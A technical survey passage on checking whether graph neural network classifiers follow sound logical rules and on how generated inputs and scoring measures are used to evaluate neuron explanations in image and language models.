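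| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, non-negative | Planted rules sound, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, large hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| Freebase, large hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |
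| WordNet, hierarchy mixed with "not" | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |
| WordNet, "cup" pattern mixed with "not" | 83.32% | 62.74% | 50% |

Every label of every standard model had a negative slope, so even the model with 99.66% accuracy had no sound Datalog rules, planted or otherwise. Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not show that a model has learned sound rules. The proof shows only that each rule has exceptions in some graphs, where a node may have far more neighbours than any node in the data. The standard models may still have followed the planted rules on the test data.

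The failures of the non-negative models on Freebase are more informative. These models are monotonic, so each planted rule that was not sound failed on one of the small graphs in the check. In the large hierarchy dataset, 48% of the planted rules failed this way, although the model was 99.67% accurate. The model may have relied on other facts that accompany a rule's condition in the data, just as the house model may have depended on surroundings that the generator left out.

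### The cost of non-negative weights

The mixed datasets also contain planted rules of the form R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z) → T(x, y), where a new fact about S can cancel a conclusion. No monotonic model can reproduce this behaviour, and the restriction to monotonic models reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 66.87% on the mixed hierarchy dataset. The usual loss of accuracy is probably smaller, because that dataset was designed to expose the problem, and in many of its negative examples R holds but S cancels the conclusion.

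On three standard benchmarks, the non-negative models were more accurate. The largest gain was on NELLv1, from 60.4% to 91.94%, but the validation data had few useful examples for choosing the classification threshold, so a poor threshold may explain some of the gain.

Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that sets only the smallest weights to zero, until a chosen share of the labels is monotonic. On the mixed hierarchy data, making more than half the labels monotonic reduced accuracy to 69.59%, and 30% of the planted rules without "not" were sound. When only some labels had to be monotonic, accuracy was 79.48%, but none of the planted rules were sound.

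### Models with scoring functions

Many models predict a missing fact R(a, b) by computing vectors for a and b and combining them with a scoring function. In 2025, Morris and colleagues showed that the merging check also works for these models if the score cannot fall when the entries of either vector rise. RESCAL, for example, computes the score hᵀM_R t, where h and t are the vectors for a and b and M_R is a matrix for the relation, so it meets the condition if M_R has no negative entries. TransE cannot meet it because its score depends on the distance between t and a shifted copy of h, which can increase or decrease when an entry of t rises.

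With maximum aggregation and RESCAL, the restriction lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.27% on the WordNet symmetry data, and 92% of the planted rules were sound. On the WordNet hierarchy data, accuracy fell from 92.69% to 88.59%, and 60% of the planted rules were sound.

A sound rule describes what the model predicts and may still be false, so a model can have many sound rules and predict poorly. For the monotonic NELLv1 model with the NAM scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible rules with a single condition were sound. The model found every true fact in the test set, but only 52% of its positive predictions were correct. Almost every rule was sound because the model predicted almost everything.

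### Mean aggregation and one small graph

A model that averages over neighbours may not be monotonic even if its weights are non-negative, because a new neighbour with low values lowers the mean. Morris and Horrocks proved that such models can still have sound rules, but only very simple ones. Their theorem states that every sound rule in EL extended with "or" and "at least n" follows from sound rules that mention only the node's own types and the kinds of edges it has.

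In the fraud example, suppose A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) is sufficient for the label "fraudulent" in every graph. An asset account that pays one business account with a criminal contact meets this condition even if it also pays m accounts that have no type and no contacts, so the model must label it fraudulent for every m. As m grows, the business account's share of the mean shrinks towards zero, and the model's output approaches its output for an asset account that pays only one untyped account with no contacts. If an output equal to the threshold also counts as fraudulent, the model must label that account fraudulent too. The simpler rule A ⊓ ∃t.⊤ is therefore sound, meaning that the model flags any asset account that pays anyone. This argument requires a setting that allows nodes without a type.

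Running the model on one small graph is enough to determine whether a rule of this simple form is sound. The graph contains a node with the listed types and one bare neighbour, joined to the node by an edge of each listed kind. If the model labels the node, the rule holds for every graph, because no real neighbour can have lower values than the bare one.

This restriction had a large effect in practice. On the WordNet symmetry data, models with mean aggregation and non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy but averaged only 0.4 sound rules of this form. All the planted rules were sound for the corresponding models with sum aggregation. Morris and Horrocks suggest that maximum or sum aggregation may be preferable where provable rules matter.

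They also offer a way to explain individual predictions of mean models, using rules that both require some neighbours and limit their number. The limit prevents anyone from diluting the mean by adding bare nodes. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, such rules had 25 conditions on average, too many for most readers to follow. However, rules of the simple form explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

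Some of the simple rules were absurd. In LUBM, one sound rule had no condition and labelled everything a publication. This fault did not show in the test results, which were good. It apparently arose because publications in the dataset have no incoming edges.

### Is "every graph" too strict?

A rule is unsound whether it fails only for nodes with 900 unusual neighbours or for half of all real nodes. Someone who uses a model only on data like its training data needs to tell these cases apart, and fidelity distinguishes them better than soundness. The standard models in the WordNet experiments predicted the planted conclusions very reliably on test data, even though every rule had exceptions elsewhere.

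With a fraud model, however, a fraudster could also use the construction that proves a rule unsound to evade detection. If each payment to some ordinary kind of account slightly lowered the payer's fraud score, a fraudster could escape detection by sending a few cents to hundreds of such accounts. If a rule is sound, no account that satisfies its condition can evade detection this way.

Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. An obvious candidate would require a rule to hold only for graphs in which no node has more than a set number of neighbours. In the B-node model that subtracts 0.01 for each D-neighbour, the rule that two C-neighbours are enough for the label is unsound without a limit, since adding 101 D-neighbours gives a logit of −3 + 4 − 1.01 = −0.01. If no node has more than 50 neighbours, the worst case is two C-neighbours and 48 D-neighbours,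 which gives a logit of 0.52, so the rule always holds.

Models with more layers are harder to check. If nodes and edges have a finite list of types and no other features, and the number of neighbours per node is limited, a GNN can distinguish only finitely many neighbourhoods, so one could try them all. With four node types, one edge type, two layers and at most three neighbours per node, there are about 1.9 million such neighbourhoods if information travels along edges in one direction. That is fewer than the 10 million model runs in Köhler and Heindorf's beam search. With up to ten neighbours per node, the number rises to about 10³⁰.

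Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, studies the closely related problem of whether a GNN assigns its label to at least one node in some graph. Without monotonicity or a limit on the number of neighbours per node, no algorithm can solve this problem for every GNN with sums and ReLUs. Limiting the number of neighbours makes it solvable, even if node features can be arbitrary fractions. But Sälzer proved that the worst-case running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the model, even with at most three neighbours per node.

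Limiting the total number of nodes also makes verification easier in theory, according to *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025), which studies GNNs that use finite-precision arithmetic. In its experiments, however, going from one node to two greatly increased the verification time.

A proof that assumes a limit is useful only if the model's input graphs stay within that limit. Atoms can form only a limited number of bonds, so a proof for nodes with at most four neighbours would cover almost every organic molecule. A payment network usually has no comparable limit on how many accounts one account can pay.

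## The same test on image and language models

Researchers also generate inputs to test explanations of image and language models. These explanations are phrases, such as "names of parks", and each usually describes a single neuron, a unit inside the network whose activation is one number per input. There is no formula for checking whether a picture or a sentence fits a phrase, so a second AI model has to supply the inputs, either a language model that writes sentences or a text-to-image model that draws pictures.

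### Sentences that fit a phrase and sentences that don't

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, introduced SASC, short for "summarize and score". It explains any function f that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron's average activation over a sentence. SASC has two steps:

1. Run f on the three-word phrases in a collection of texts. Show a language model 30 phrases, drawn at random from the 50 with the highest values, and have it propose five explanations.
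2. For each explanation, have the language model write ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. Return the explanation with the highest score.

score = (average of f on matching sentences − average of f on the others) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of f over the original collection.

The subtraction removes a high baseline. If f is about 5 for every text, the matching sentences average about 5 whatever the explanation is, but the difference is about 0. Köhler and Heindorf's response score has no second term, so a high score could come from a model that gives a high logit to any small graph. Subtracting the same baseline from every class expression's score would not change the ranking, but it would show whether an output of 12.52 is unusual.

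To test SASC, Singh and colleagues built 54 functions with known answers. Each one measures how close a text is to a key phrase, such as "related to math", in the vector space of a language model. The table shows how often SASC recovered the phrase with and without the scoring step.

| Setting | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant text collection | 88% | 75% |
| Collection chosen at random from the 54 datasets | 67% | 54% |
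| Noise added to f in the first step | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most in the last row, where the noise affected only the first step and not the scores. The functions are a favourable case, however, because each responds to one topic that a short phrase can name. Singh and colleagues note that SASC cannot describe a function that responds to an incoherent set of inputs.

They also compared SASC's explanations of components of the language model BERT with explanations written by people. SASC's explanations scored higher in 61% of cases and averaged 1.6, against 1.0 for the human ones. But SASC uses the same score to pick the best of five candidates. If f varies by one σ within each group of ten sentences, a score has a standard error of 0.45, and the best of five equally good candidates appears about 0.5 better than it is. Unless the comparison used new sentences, luck could explain much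 of the gap.

### Generated pictures and control photographs

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, apply the idea to neurons in image classifiers. A text-to-image model draws pictures from a neuron's description. CoSy then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on control images, which are ordinary photographs from the classifier's validation data. It uses two measures:

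AUC = share of all pairs of one control and one generated image in which the generated image has the higher activation

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect. MAD, the mean activation difference, has no upper limit.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five control photographs are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three possible descriptions, using four generated pictures for each.

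| Description | Activations on generated pictures | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | 2.5, 4, 5, 6.5 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| "harbour" | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| "ship" | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 13.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 |

For "lighthouse", the picture with an activation of 2.5 scores higher than three of the five photographs and the other pictures score higher than all five, so the AUC is 18/20. "Ship" has the same MAD because one picture has an extreme activation, but its AUC is close to chance.

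Kopf and colleagues checked both measures on neurons in the output layers of four classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to 0 for random ones. Because random names are easy to reject, the check does not show that CoSy can distinguish a correct description from a slightly wrong one, such as "terrier" for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

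### Checking labels and searching for them

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use generated pictures only to check labels. Their method, SemanticLens, chooses a neuron's label by comparing real image patches that activate it strongly with a list of candidate phrases. For the check, they generate 40 pictures for every phrase on the list and rescale the neuron's mean activation:

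score = (mean for the chosen label − lowest mean for any label) / (highest mean − lowest mean)

When the candidates were 1,000 class names, SemanticLens's labels for the last layer of one classifier scored 0.75 on average, and random labels scored 0.06. With a different list, with 1,344 labels, the averages were 0.45 and 0.09. Scores from different lists are not directly comparable, because the highest and lowest means depend on what else is on the list.

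In the earliest layers that Dreyer and colleagues tested, random labels scored about 0.5. The formula divides by the gap between the highest and lowest means, so a small gap alone cannot raise the score, although they attribute the result to it. Random labels score 0.5 on average when the means are 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and also when they are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. When the means are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the average is 0.2. An average of 0.5 for random labels therefore suggests that no label stands out, but the best label on the list still scores 1.

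*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to search for a neuron's label, which makes it the method most similar to Köhler and Heindorf's beam search. A language model receives a list of labels with their scores and proposes a new one. A text-to-image model generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on them is the new label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, LINE returns the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the best starting label was "pool table", which scored 0.88. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

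LINE uses no control set during the search. For a single neuron, this doesn't change how labels rank by MAD, because the mean and standard deviation on the control images are the same for every label. But LINE therefore searches for high values of a quantity that is then used to score it in CoSy. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test on real photographs. They used a separate model, SigLIP, to rate how well each photograph matched the label, and calculated the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations. The table gives averages over six classifiers and other image models.

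| Labels | AUC | MAD | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| LINE's best starting label, without a search | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, searching with another image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |

The search clearly raised both scores on generated pictures but barely changed the correlation on real ones. In three of the six models, the starting labels had a higher correlation than the labels the search found. The house experiment had a more severe version of this problem. Its expressions with the highest outputs fitted real data poorly, while LINE's labels did not get worse on average.

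LINE and the CoSy benchmark normally both use the text-to-image model SDXL. In the last row, LINE searched with a different generator, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect in MAD fell from 0.97 to 0.67, so about 30% of the lead came from sharing a generator with the benchmark.

### When the generator misses the concept or adds to it

Köhler and Heindorf's procedure guarantees that the root satisfies the expression. A text-to-image model's pictures may not match the description, so a low score can mean that either the description or the pictures are wrong. Among the labelling methods that Kopf and colleagues compared, MILAN had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. It often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. Zaigrajew and colleagues saw the same problem with "weighted axis", a phrase that their language model proposed before arriving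 at "weight bar".

Image generators also add things the prompt doesn't mention. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, point out that evaluations of text-to-image models mostly check whether the requested elements appear and overlook what else the model draws. If pictures of a snorkel nearly always include blue water, a neuron that responds to blue water will score well for "snorkel". A control set of ordinary photographs doesn't correct this, because few of them show the sea. The graph generator instead adds too little, so a high output cannot come from something the explanation doesn't mention.

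Mentioning an object in a prompt can make it appear in the picture even when it isn't wanted. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) describes prompts that mention a tiger only as a comparison for a sports coach. In one picture the coach has a tiger's head, and in another the coach looks normal but a tiger appears on the team's emblem. None of the evaluation methods in that study detected subtle errors like the second. A description such as "striped animals other than zebras" might likewise produce zebras. Graph generators also have trouble with negation, but a program can check each finished graph exactly.

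Singh and colleagues warn that a language model may also write flawed control sentences, which are meant not to match the explanation, and they suggest sampling ordinary text instead. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instructs the language model to write its neutral sentences on a completely unrelated topic. This makes an accidental match less likely but weakens the comparison. If the control for "names of rivers" is sentences about tax law, the two sets differ in many ways, and a neuron that responds to geography in general would pass the test. Sentences about mountains would be a better control, for the same reason that a matched pattern is a better control on graphs.

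Zaigrajew and colleagues made matched controls for real photographs by using an image-editing model to try to remove only the labelled object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding neuron to nearly zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place, changed something else or introduced artefacts, so someone had to inspect the pictures. Changing one node's type in a graph avoids these problems.

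### Synthetic pictures against natural ones

CoSy's two sets of images differ in style as well as content. A neuron that responds to dramatic lighting could score well for any description if the generator favours such lighting. Kopf and colleagues found that output neurons respond slightly more strongly to generated pictures of a class than to photographs of it, though the responses overlap heavily. In their test with random names, the pictures were also synthetic but the average AUC stayed near 0.5, so style alone did not raise the scores of output neurons on average. It could still do so for particular neurons or in other layers.

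Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found a difference in the other direction. They generated pictures from lists of the objects in real photographs and compared activations on the two in a late hidden layer. For neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph, activation was higher on the photograph in 66% of pairs. When the generator also received the photograph, the figure was 74%. For neurons that had responded strongly to the photograph, it was over 90%, but neurons chosen for high activation on one image of a pair are likely to have lower activation on the other, whatever its style. The generator may also have left out some of the listed objects.

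Generated pictures can also be too uniform. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* that GPT-Image-1, one of their three generators, often draws a concept in recurring styles. Two hundred such pictures may therefore cover fewer than 200 distinct cases, just as 100 graphs generated from a short class expression may all be identical.

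Generating the control images too, with the same model but from unrelated descriptions, can reduce the effect of style. SASC does this with sentences, and SemanticLens's scale does it implicitly, because it compares each label only with other labels' generated images.

### Which measures can be trusted

A good measure should score a correct description higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this property. They give the example of a neuron that responds only to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct description, "pet", has perfect precision and recall. "Dog" also has perfect precision, because the neuron responds to every dog, but its recall is only 2/3. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 1/2.

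Their two tests start from the correct labels for a set of inputs, which mark where the concept is present. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. The table gives the share of neurons for which each measure fell noticeably, averaged over several image and language models.

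| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| CoSy's AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a measure had to exceed 90% on both tests, and also in a version with idealised neurons. Only five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. Both of CoSy's measures failed the missing labels test.

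For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the 10 images in 10,000 that show a certain object, and 0 on the rest. The correct description gives a difference in means of 10. A description that covers only five of the ten images moves the other five into the comparison group, whose mean rises to 50/9,995, or about 0.005. The difference in means falls only to 9.995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

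These tests used labelled real data, but Oikarinen and colleagues also explain what the results imply for generated inputs. A test like CoSy counts an image as showing the concept only if the generator drew it from the description. Some control photographs also show the concept, so some positive labels are always missing. Missing labels would lower a correct description's F1 score but barely change its AUC or MAD. This insensitivity makes AUC and MAD usable with generated inputs, but it also prevents them from detecting descriptions that are too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports the same bias in a score for descriptions of language-model features. Broad descriptions score badly because some of the generated text does not activate the feature, while slightly narrow ones score well.

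The response score for graphs has this bias too, since only its length penalty discourages unnecessary conditions. Fidelity does not fully solve the problem, because it is the measure that Oikarinen and colleagues call accuracy, which failed both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining them into F1. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports two separate scores, an AUC on generated images and a correlation on real ones. For class expressions, precision could be the share of generated graphs that get the label. Recall could be the share of real nodes labeled positive by the model that satisfy the expression. The earlier rule that was never wrong but covered only 10 of 500 positive nodes would have an F1 of about 0.04 if all its generated graphs got the label. Unrealistic graphs could still distort the precision.
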